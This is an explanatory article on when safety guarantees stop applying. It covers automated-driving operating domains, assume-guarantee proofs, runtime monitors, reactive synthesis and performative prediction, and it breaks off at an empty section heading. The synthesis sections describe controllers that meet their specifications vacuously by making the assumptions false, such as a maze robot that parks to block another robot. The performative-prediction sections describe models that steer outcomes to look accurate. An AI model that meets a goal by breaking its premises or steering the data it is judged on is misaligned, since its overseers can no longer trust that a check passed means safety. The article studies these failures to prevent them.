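# When an AI system or an adversary pushes conditions outside the domain of a safety guarantee

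## What a safety guarantee assumes, and who can change it

A safety guarantee is a proved or statistically supported statement that a system meets its safety specification while stated assumptions hold. Engineers have long produced such statements for aircraft controllers, medical devices and nuclear shutdown systems, and for about a decade researchers have tried to extend them to systems that contain machine learning. The assumptions concern the system's surroundings, such as how slippery the road is, how much noise a sensor adds and how people nearby behave. Some of these conditions stay the same whatever the system does, but others change because the system acts, because people respond to it, or because someone is trying to make the guarantee fail. If conditions change enough to violate the assumptions, the guarantee stops applying, even if it contains no mistake.

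### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can audit.

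The formal definition shows how the guarantee depends on the world model. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the system's next observation. It returns a set because the modeler may not know the odds well enough to commit to one distribution. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, which is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. This procedure checks the policy only against the world model, so if the model is wrong, the result may not hold in the real world.

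The set of conditions under which a guarantee applies is its operating domain. Automated driving has the most developed version, the operational design domain (ODD). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including limits on weather, geography, time of day and traffic. The idea is now entering law. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that a draft regulation on approving such vehicles will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

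According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft global rules, a manufacturer's description of the ODD must include roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and the traffic context. A car's driving may well affect some of these conditions, such as how people walk and drive around it, but not others, such as the weather.

### If A, then G

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out the logic for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls physical equipment. An analyst first proves a property of a model. Call this Ĝ. An assumption A then connects the model to the real machine and its surroundings. If the analyst has established Ĝ, and A is true, the real system has the corresponding property G:

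(Ĝ and A) ⇒ G

Once Ĝ is proved, we are left with "if A, then G". If A is false, this implication is still true, but it gives no information about G. The system may remain safe by luck, but the guarantee no longer gives a reason to expect it.

Safety evidence from testing also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a car that drives a million miles without trouble, from which one might infer a failure rate below one per million miles in the same operating domain. They add that this inference could stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, estimate how much such evidence supports when future use resembles past use. With no other information, n hours without failure give roughly even odds of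 another n hours without failure. With 95% prior confidence that the design contains no faults, the same n hours support an expectation of about 10n more.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and few concerned the system's surroundings. Each assumption could carry several labels. Of all the labels, 53.8% were for modeling choices, 7.1% for the environment and other agents, and less than 6% for human behavior. The classification defines the environment category as exogenous and has no category for conditions that the system itself changes. The survey left out research on human interaction and on security, where assumptions about people and surroundings are probably more common, so these shares describe control and verification research, not engineering as a whole.

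Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m before the brakes act and 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop. Let A be the assumption that nobody steps into the road less than 15 m ahead, and let G be the property that the car hits nobody who steps out. The stopping-distance calculation proves that A implies G.

Now suppose that pedestrians along the route learn that this car always yields, and begin to step out when it is 12 m away. The car travels 5 m before the brakes act, which leaves 7 m for braking, so it reaches the pedestrian at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 7) ≈ 5.5 m/s, or about 20 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies, because the car's consistent yielding has led pedestrians to step out at a shorter distance than the proof assumes. The brakes, sensors and software all worked as specified.

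### How a condition changes

Write e for a condition on which the guarantee depends, here the distance at which people step out. Its next value is

e′ = f(e, u, w)

where u is the system's action and w is everything else that bears on the condition. The car is inside its operating domain while e is at least 15 m.

Exogenous drift comes through w and would have happened without the system. For example, a school opens beside the road, and children step out at shorter distances than commuters did.

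The system itself affects conditions through u, and this can happen without any learning. For example, a car that stops at the curb to let a passenger out hides part of the sidewalk, so the next car in the fleet encounters people stepping out from behind it at close range.

People's reactions also enter through w, but here w depends on the policy. The pedestrians at 12 m are an example. A single act of yielding changes their behavior little, but they act differently once they have worked out that the car always yields. A trial that lasts an afternoon would probably miss this effect.

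An adversary chooses w to push e out of the domain. For example, someone who wants to stop a delivery van can step out at 12 m on purpose. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what an adversary will do, because the adversary can pick an event that has rarely occurred. A guarantee against adversaries therefore needs a threat model, which is the set W of actions it claims to cover, and it must hold for the worst action in W.

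Engineers can't tell from a log full of people stepping out at 12 m which of these processes produced it, and the right response depends on the cause. If the cause is a new school, engineers can measure again and prove the car safe at 8.7 m/s, the speed from which it stops within 12 m. If pedestrians are responding to the car's yielding, a slower car that still always yields may lead them to step out at 10 m, and the new proof would then no longer apply, just like the old one.

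In each of these cases the condition really changes, but a system can also be deceived about a condition, whether or not it has changed. Let ê be the value of e that the sensors report. The dangerous case is a true e of 12 m with a reported ê of 20 m, whether a fault or an attacker caused the gap. The reverse, in which a false signal makes the car brake for nobody, is mostly a nuisance, though a car following close behind could hit it. Better sensors bring ê closer to e, but they do not move pedestrians back to 15 m.

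### A guard is only as good as its model

Bloomfield and Rushby write from the dependability tradition in engineering, which requires a near-complete understanding of how a critical component works before anyone relies on it. They consider that understanding infeasible for machine-learned components and call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Their approach puts as little trust as possible in the learned parts by having a simpler, conventionally built guard check each proposed action and override the unsafe ones.

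*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), a shorter paper by the same two authors, points out that such a guard essentially simulates the proposed action in a model of the world. If the model is wrong, the check is worthless, however carefully engineers built the guard; as the longer report puts it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

They divide the model in two. The local model records what is currently around the system, such as the road layout, the other cars and a pedestrian on the left. The domain model describes how such things behave, from tire friction to human reaction times. They worry mainly about the local model, because a self-driving car builds it using learned perception. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept switching her classification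 between vehicle, bicycle and other labels and never established where she was heading, so a guard that relied on the same local model would have had no trajectory to check.

With the pedestrians at 12 m, the error is in the domain model, even if the local model is perfect. The domain model assumes that people keep a distance they no longer keep, so a guard that uses it will approve 10 m/s until someone steps out.

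This matters for the remedy that Bloomfield and Rushby favor, a backup guard with its own simple sensor and a very narrow operating domain, which they call a micro-ODD. Their example is emergency braking for forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Such a guard avoids the learned perception system, and they think strong assurance for it is feasible, though it would cause harsh stops and some false alarms. But an emergency brake is subject to the same physics as the main one. If it also takes 0.5 s to act and brakes at 5 m/s², it still needs 15 m to stop, so it protects against a bad local model but not against people who have changed their habits.

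Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general worry that models are wrong by arguing that a world model should represent its own uncertainty and the domain in which each of its parts applies. The strength of the guarantee would then reflect the reliability of the model. In their illustration, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each encounter with a pedestrian is a step, this lower bound over 100 encounters is about 99% when ε = 0.0001, but only about 37% when ε = 0.01.

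The arithmetic is correct, but ε now depends on how pedestrians behave, and the car's yielding can raise it. An engineer who estimates ε in the first month of service needs a bound that will still hold once people have learned that the car yields.

Their other approach is to give the model a set of possible human behaviors, without probabilities, and require the verifier to prove safety for every one. This covers adaptation if the set is wide enough, but a wide set restricts what the verifier can certify. If the set includes people who step out 1 m in front of the car, the verifier can certify the car only up to about 1.5 m/s, a walking pace. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) had already warned in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that models this inclusive would produce too many spurious failures when verifying a car in city traffic. A narrower set permits a useful car but leaves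 open whether people will behave only in the ways the set includes.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems like a good reason to write one, but making them explicit is more an aim than current practice. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that the learned world models now used in robotics and driving often leave operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints outside the model.

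### What a verifier could check about A

No verifier can prove from the car's design alone that pedestrians will keep their distance. It can still establish a good deal about A.

It can work out how weak A can be while the guarantee still holds. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) starts from a specification that no system could meet in an unrestricted environment, and computes a least restrictive condition on the environment under which some system could. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) takes a finished design and finds the largest set of departures from the normal environment that the design tolerates. Designers can use such results to compare designs. For example, the car needs pedestrians to stay 15 m away at 10 m/s but only 10.4 m away at 8 m/s, so at the lower speed it would have remained safe after the change to 12 m.

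A verifier can also supply a monitor that checks the assumptions, A, while the system runs. Seshia and colleagues ask for the weakest assumptions that suffice for the specification, but accept somewhat stronger ones if those are easier to monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an automated car continually check that it is inside its operational design domain (ODD) and, if it is not, hand control to a backup that relies on weaker assumptions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the idea to perception. Formally verifying the neural network together with its sensor and the weather is infeasible, so the method derives the conditions that the rest of the system needs the network's outputs to meet, then checks the outputs against them at run time.

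A monitor of this sort would detect someone stepping out at 12 m too late for the car to stop. To warn in time, it would have to track something that changes earlier, such as the shortest distance at which anyone stepped out each week. If that figure falls from 22 m to 19 m to 17 m, engineers can act before it reaches 15 m. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators for this purpose. These are thresholds on lesser claims, such as keeping one meter from pedestrians, and a violation gives warning before a critical claim fails.

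An alarm is useful only if a failure of A signals danger. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) split an assumption into parts that available monitors can track. They prove that once A has failed, the chance that the system is still safe is at most the sum of two terms, one for the model and one for the assumption. Operators should take the alarm seriously if this sum is small, but they learn very little from it if the sum is close to 1.

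The hardest thing to check is whether A stays true under the system's own policy. Let D be the operating domain and π the policy. The verifier must show that

f(e, π(e), w) is in D, for every e in D and every w in W

where W has to include the ways in which people may come to respond to π. Given f and W, this is a mathematical problem like any other, if sometimes a very large one. The definition of guaranteed safe AI already asks for the ingredients: the world model should cover all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and should err on the side of including too much. For the braking distance, mechanics supplies f. For the pedestrians, f would have to state how close people step out after months of meeting a car that always yields, and no number of braking tests on a closed track will reveal that.

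## Controllers that meet their specification by breaking its assumptions

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises a team's owners to win the next match, as long as none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning. If the match goes badly, the coach can also keep it by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes, because the promise then no longer applies. Any statement of the form "if A, then G" has this weakness, since someone who can make A false can make the statement true without achieving G.

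In the braking example, the engineers proved that A implies G for a car that already existed. In reactive synthesis, the specification comes first. A designer writes assumptions and guarantees in formal logic, and an algorithm either constructs a controller that satisfies "A implies G" whatever the environment does or reports that none exists. A reactive controller runs indefinitely and responds to inputs, like the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection.

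The algorithm treats the task as a game between the system and its environment, and it accepts any winning strategy for the system. The system loses only if the assumption A holds and the guarantee G fails, so it wins whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

Bloem and colleagues give a small specification in which this goes wrong. The environment can send a request r, and the system can answer with a grant g:

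(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g)

Here □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", ○ "in the next time step" and W "until, if ever". The assumptions are that requests keep coming forever, and that after each request no new one comes until there has been a grant. The guarantee is that a grant comes in the step after each request.

A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. Once the environment has sent a request, it can either send another, which breaks the rule against repeating requests, or stay silent forever, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming. Either way A is false, so the specification is satisfied.

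Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should meet four goals. The usual method secures only "Be Correct!", which means that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do. "Don't be Lazy!" means that the controller should fulfill the guarantees as well as possible even after an assumption has failed. "Never Give Up!" means that when no strategy works against every environment, the controller should still try, because the actual environment may not be the worst one. "Cooperate!" means that the controller should let the environment meet the assumptions, or even help it do so. None of the eleven approaches they compared met all four goals.

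### A robot that blocks the corridor

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Much practical work therefore uses a fragment called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), for which polynomial time is enough. Its core is the formula

(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) → (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ)

where □◇S means that situations of type S keep recurring forever. If the environment keeps returning to each of its A's, the system must keep returning to each of its G's.

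*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot starts in the lower right corner and has to keep visiting that corner and the upper left one. A moving obstacle starts in the lower left corner. In each round the obstacle moves by at most one cell, then the robot does the same, and neither can enter an occupied cell.

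If the obstacle could do anything, it could stay in the middle forever, and the robot would have no solution. So the designers assumed that the obstacle is another robot with its own goals and keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. This makes a sensible strategy possible. The robot waits until the obstacle has gone up through the middle, moves into the lower middle cell, and waits there until the obstacle has reached the upper right. The way to the upper left is then clear, and the two return in the same manner.

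The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. If the obstacle does not move at first, the robot enters the middle passage and stays there, so the obstacle can never get to the upper right. If the obstacle goes up, the robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there, so the obstacle can never return to it. In both cases the robot never visits the upper left corner, but it satisfies the specification because it has made the assumption false.

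The algorithm computes the set of states from which the robot can win, which includes any state from which the robot can keep the obstacle away from a goal forever. The robot was not rewarded for blocking, as a system that learns from feedback can be. The blocking strategy also has fewer states. The strategy from slugs has 10, while the one that Majumdar and colleagues eventually obtained for the same maze has 46. With 20 rows, the numbers are 64 and 5,799.

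The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for all five maze sizes tested. Under changed rules, the obstacle could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. The standard algorithm then returned strategies that reach the robot's goals.

### Keeping the assumptions possible

One repair is to use strict implication, which requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. A safety property excludes some bad event, so a finite record can show a violation. With the request and grant formula, a system that withholds the first grant loses because it breaks its guarantee one step after the request, when the environment has not yet broken any assumption.

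But suppose the guarantee is only that each request eventually gets a grant, □(r → ◇g). This is a liveness property, so no finite record can show a violation, because the grant might still come. A system that never grants anything therefore breaks its guarantee at no particular moment, and Bloem and colleagues show that it can again meet its specification by breaking the assumptions. The maze has the same weakness, since the goals of both machines are liveness properties.

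Designers can also limit themselves to assumptions that the environment can meet no matter what the system does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* required this of the assumptions it computed, and *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) computes such assumptions in polynomial time for a broad class of games. To check an assumption A, one tests whether the environment can win a game against the system by fulfilling A. If it can, every controller that synthesis produces is assumption-preserving, meaning that it never prevents the environment from meeting A.

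Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The assumption in the maze example fails it because the robot can physically block the obstacle, so the obstacle is not guaranteed to reach its corners. Most tasks in which two machines share a corridor would fail it too.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the controller. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, after every finite history that can arise under it, the environment still has some way to continue that meets its liveness assumptions. Let L be the set of infinite runs that are possible under the controller, let L_A be the set of runs in which those assumptions hold, and let pre(·) stand for all finite beginnings of a set of runs. The condition is

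pre(L) = pre(L ∩ L_A)

The robot from slugs violates it as soon as it parks for good, whereas the robot that waits and then passes satisfies it.

This condition concerns what could still happen at each point, so it can't be checked on one run at a time. Two robots might both wait in the lower right while the obstacle stays in the lower left. If the obstacle left, one robot would let it come and go, while the other would occupy the lower left corner for good. If the obstacle never moves, both robots produce the same run, although only one is non-conflicting. A GR(1) guarantee, like any formula of linear temporal logic, is true or false of single runs. A designer therefore can't express the condition as another guarantee, and an engineer who has only the log of that run can't tell the robots apart.

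The algorithm itself has to change. The standard one finds the winning states with three nested loops, each of which grows or shrinks a set of states until it stops changing. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth. If the robot is keeping the obstacle from a goal in some state, this loop admits that state only if some path from it still leads to progress. With n states and d nested loops, the number of steps grows as n to the power of d/2, with the exponent rounded up, so it is quadratic for both three and four loops.

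That bound applies to algorithms that handle whole sets of states at once, and a version that goes through states one by one has a worse bound than its standard counterpart. In the original mazes, the new algorithm was about ten times slower, taking 201 seconds instead of 21 on the maze with 20 rows. The slowdown seems acceptable, since the faster answer was useless.

The proof also needs every run that meets the robot's goals to meet the obstacle's goals. If some runs don't, the designer adds the missing assumptions to the robot's goals. In effect, the robot then has to ensure that the obstacle reaches its destination, which is close to what Bloem and colleagues mean by "Cooperate!".

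### When an assumption fails anyway

The assumption A can be false even when the controller blocks no one. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 or more arrive, a controller built only to satisfy the implication may stop serving planes altogether, because the implication is true whenever its assumption is false.

One form of tolerance is k-resilience. A k-resilient controller keeps its guarantees through up to k violations of its safety assumptions, provided that it then has enough time without violations to recover. With k = 2, the flight controller would serve every plane even if the limit was broken in two time steps before a recovery period. This helps, but it still assumes that at most k violations occur between recovery periods, and a controller may be able to affect that too. If the controller delays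 planes in a way that makes later arrivals bunch together, a third violation may occur before it has recovered.

If violations continue indefinitely, designers may have to change the specification. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start from a recorded sequence of events that violated the assumptions. They look for weaker assumptions that allow those events and, if necessary, weaker guarantees, so that a controller exists again.

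One example is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. Suppose that one day they do. If the designers only delete the assumption, no controller can satisfy both guarantees. If they also delete one of the guarantees, the result is a pump that is always on or always off. A finer repair keeps the pump off whenever there is methane and runs it when the water is high and there is no methane. This gives up only the case where the two guarantees conflict.

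In all five of their case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found that the learned repairs were better than plain deletion under an ordering they define, which prefers stronger guarantees and stronger assumptions. Most earlier work instead looked for the weakest assumptions that suffice, so that the controller works in as many environments as possible. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one recorded failure is little evidence, and that weakening an assumption in the wrong direction may force designers to give up a guarantee after the next failure. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) limits repairs differently, allowing them to change assumptions about what the robot's own skills achieve but not a set of "hard" assumptions.

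The search is slow (it went through 4,571 candidate specifications for the mine pump), so designers would have to predict likely failures and prepare the repairs in advance. A faster search would still not reveal whether the controller caused A to fail, because the recorded events show only that it failed. If the controller did cause the failure, as with the pedestrians at 12 m, the repaired assumption may fail in the same way.

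*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) combines tolerance with the ban on blocking. Its example is a vacuum cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. The robot could meet this specification by standing next to a door so that it can never open, or by stopping all cleaning because one door is stuck. Computing a single strategy that avoids both faults takes doubly exponential time with the obvious method, so the paper instead computes a library with one non-blocking strategy for each subset of doors. For ten doors, the library has 1,024 entries, which is large but feasible.

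While the robot runs, it keeps a score for each door. The score returns to 1 whenever the door opens, and otherwise shrinks by a fraction α in each time step. Every opening also reduces that door's α, so the score falls more slowly for doors that have opened often. Suppose α starts at 0.1 and halves with each opening. After 20 steps shut, a door that has never opened has a score of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, while a door that has opened five times has a score of about 0.94.

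The robot picks strategies from the library at random, with probabilities that depend on these scores. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the robot eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that do keep opening. In their benchmarks this took a few hundred steps.

The method can handle residents whose habits are unknown, but its proof assumes that the robot's strategy doesn't affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot blocks none of them. The proof therefore doesn't cover residents who start shutting the bedroom door because the robot comes in too often.

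### What the model has to contain

A non-conflicting strategy leaves the environment some way to meet its assumptions, but the real environment may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their condition presupposes a "maximally flexible" environment. In the maze, the robot waits in the lower middle cell while the obstacle is on its way to the upper right. If the obstacle first had to return to the lower left to recharge its battery, the robot would block its path, and each would wait for the other forever. The algorithm could not find this conflict because the model did not include the battery.

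Leaving the robot's own effects out of the model is just as damaging. The algorithm can recognize blocking only because the model includes the rule that two machines can't share a cell. Suppose a designer used the version in which the obstacle can jump over the robot for a real obstacle that can't jump. No strategy can make the assumption false in that model, so every winning strategy is non-conflicting, including one in which the robot sits in the passage until the obstacle has jumped over it. The proof would be valid for the model, but a robot following that strategy would leave the real obstacle stuck.

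The pedestrians are a harder case, because the car passes the test even if the model of the street is accurate. A car that always yields never prevents anyone from staying 15 m away. Whatever has happened so far, people could go back to keeping their distance, but they don't, because the car now yields when they step out early. Non-conflicting strategies ensure only that the environment can still meet A, while the guarantee requires that it does. The maze example meets this requirement by assuming that the obstacle pursues its own goals whenever it can. That is reasonable for a second robot programmed to visit two corners, but pedestrians have no goal of staying 15 m away from cars.

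A designer could try to model pedestrians with the goals they actually have. Bloem and colleagues describe rational synthesis, in which every participant has its own objective and follows a strategy that serves it well. If pedestrians want to cross soon without getting hit, such a model could predict that they will step out earlier in front of a car that always yields, and the algorithm could look for a car that yields less predictably or drives more slowly. However, the method takes everyone's objectives as known. The algorithm can't find out how much risk people will accept to save a few seconds, so the designer has to supply that number.

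## How a deployed model changes the data it will face

Designers can sometimes predict how people will respond to a system without knowing what those people want. If they can measure how conditions differ from one version of the system to the next, they can treat the response as a function of the version deployed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) built a theory of machine learning on this idea in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely.

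Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, which measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

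PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Changing the model's parameters θ changes both its predictions and the data used to judge them. A test on data collected before deployment captures only the change in predictions.

### A coin that depends on its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and announces a probability of heads of 1/2 + θx. The actual probability is

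1/2 + μx + εθx

where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and take the tosses with x = +1, since the others mirror them.

Before any forecast affects the coin, heads comes up 70% of the time, so ordinary learning gives θ = 0.2. Once the forecaster announces 70%, heads comes up 72% of the time. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.22, which raises the frequency to 72.2%, and the next round gives 0.222. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.222. At that value the forecast matches the frequency, so further retraining changes nothing. This model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces.

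Another model has a lower performative risk. With squared error as the loss, the risk works out to

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. This performatively optimal model announces 75% when the actual frequency is 72.5%. The exaggeration pays because a stronger forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The risk is 0.2020 for the ordinary model, 0.2006 for the stable one and 0.2000 for the optimal one.

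The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two ways a model can predict well. It can fit the data as they are, which the survey calls learning, or shift the data to where prediction is easier, which it calls steering.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. An engineer can collect data under the current model, retrain on it, and see whether the result is the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimality has no such test, because checking it requires comparing every model on the data that model would produce. Passing the stability test can also be misleading. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never give a reason to change them.

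### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The coin's forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, because announcing heads makes heads more likely. Similarly, when a platform expects people to like a video, it displays the video prominently, which brings it more views. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating. If an app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Setting ε to −0.1 makes the coin's forecasts self-defeating too. Retraining then gives 0.2, 0.18 and 0.182, which alternate above and below the stable value of about 0.1818.

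The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects make economic forecasting impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

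A curve with a jump can miss the diagonal. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces the outcome 1, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. That produces the outcome 0, and the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Each forecast is off by 1, the largest possible error, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would be off by 1/2. More data would not help, because no stable model exists.

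### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the response is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss. The theorem uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the deployed model. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
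- The loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it is a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere. Its slope then grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the bottom.
- The loss is β-smooth if moving a data point by one unit changes that slope by at most β. (The original theorem also limits how fast the slope changes with the parameters.)

Retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β.

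To see why, take two models a distance r apart. Their data distributions differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεr at any point. Since each slope rises by at least γ per unit, the models that minimize the two losses are at most βεr/γ apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to exactly one stable model from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance. For the coin, the factor is 0.1, so each round removes nine tenths of the error.

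If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of that range, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however small ε is. If the theorem's conditions hold and the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart.

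Engineers choose the loss, so they can increase γ by adding a penalty on large parameters. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that a heavy penalty may eliminate the stable models worth having. The sensitivity ε is harder to control because it depends on how people respond to the model.

### Convergence and safety

A safety guarantee needs more than convergence, as the pedestrians show. Suppose they step out whenever the car is at least 1.2 seconds away. At 10 m/s this is 12 m, so engineers reduce the speed to 8.7 m/s, at which the car can stop within 12 m. But at that speed people step out as close as 10.5 m, so the car is again too fast. The next revisions, to 8.0 m/s and 7.6 m/s, have the same problem. The speeds approach 7 m/s, where the stopping distance and the stepping-out distance are both 8.4 m.

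This process converges, but every version along the way is unsafe because its proof relies on the distance people kept from the previous version. If the engineers knew the 1.2-second rule, they could choose a speed of 7 m/s or less from the start, and the proof would hold from the first day. Knowing only that the process eventually converges would not be enough for them to choose that speed.

### Strong and abrupt responses

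Many real responses to a model are neither weak nor smooth. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual assumptions that restrict a model's influence "patently false in practice", mainly because institutions often act on thresholds. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help.

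Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when εβ/γ is slightly above the theorem's threshold of 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response is linear in the parameters.

The difficulty goes away if an institution may choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider algorithms that update after each round and have "no regret", meaning that their average loss per round ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that, for any distribution map, a random choice among all the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, with an error that shrinks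 to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest is enough to make the forecasts converge. After a first forecast of 0, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2, which is also the optimal forecast. In general, however, a stable mixture may be far from optimal, and in some constructed cases stable models have the highest performative risk of any model.

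This kind of stability also holds only on average. In the example, the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1 even as the forecasts settle. If a safety guarantee assumed that the outcome stays at 0, the mixture would keep violating that assumption.

The online approach needs many deployments, but a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* presents a method that needs only roughly d × log(1/δ) deployments for a model with d parameters and a permitted error δ. The number needed by the earlier method grows as a power of 1/δ.

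### Changes from outside

The basic theory attributes every change in the data to the model, although some would have happened anyway. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine endogenous and exogenous change in one formula:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Here Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is its share of the data in round t. If the share is always at least α, the condition on sensitivity loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). If the model does not affect half the data, people can respond to it twice as strongly before the theorem stops applying.

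The stable model now changes whenever Pₜ does, so retraining has to keep adjusting to it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss over always having the current stable model is at most proportional to the initial error plus the total distance the stable model moves. They tested this in a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people. Retraining did better when the outside component's share shrank quickly if that component changed at random each round, but when its share stayed large if the component was fixed.

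This helps with the log of people stepping out at 12 m, because engineers can retrain without knowing whether a new school or the car's yielding caused the change. But to know whether the theorem applies, they need separate values for α and ε, which they can't get from the log.

### Changing people and learning about them

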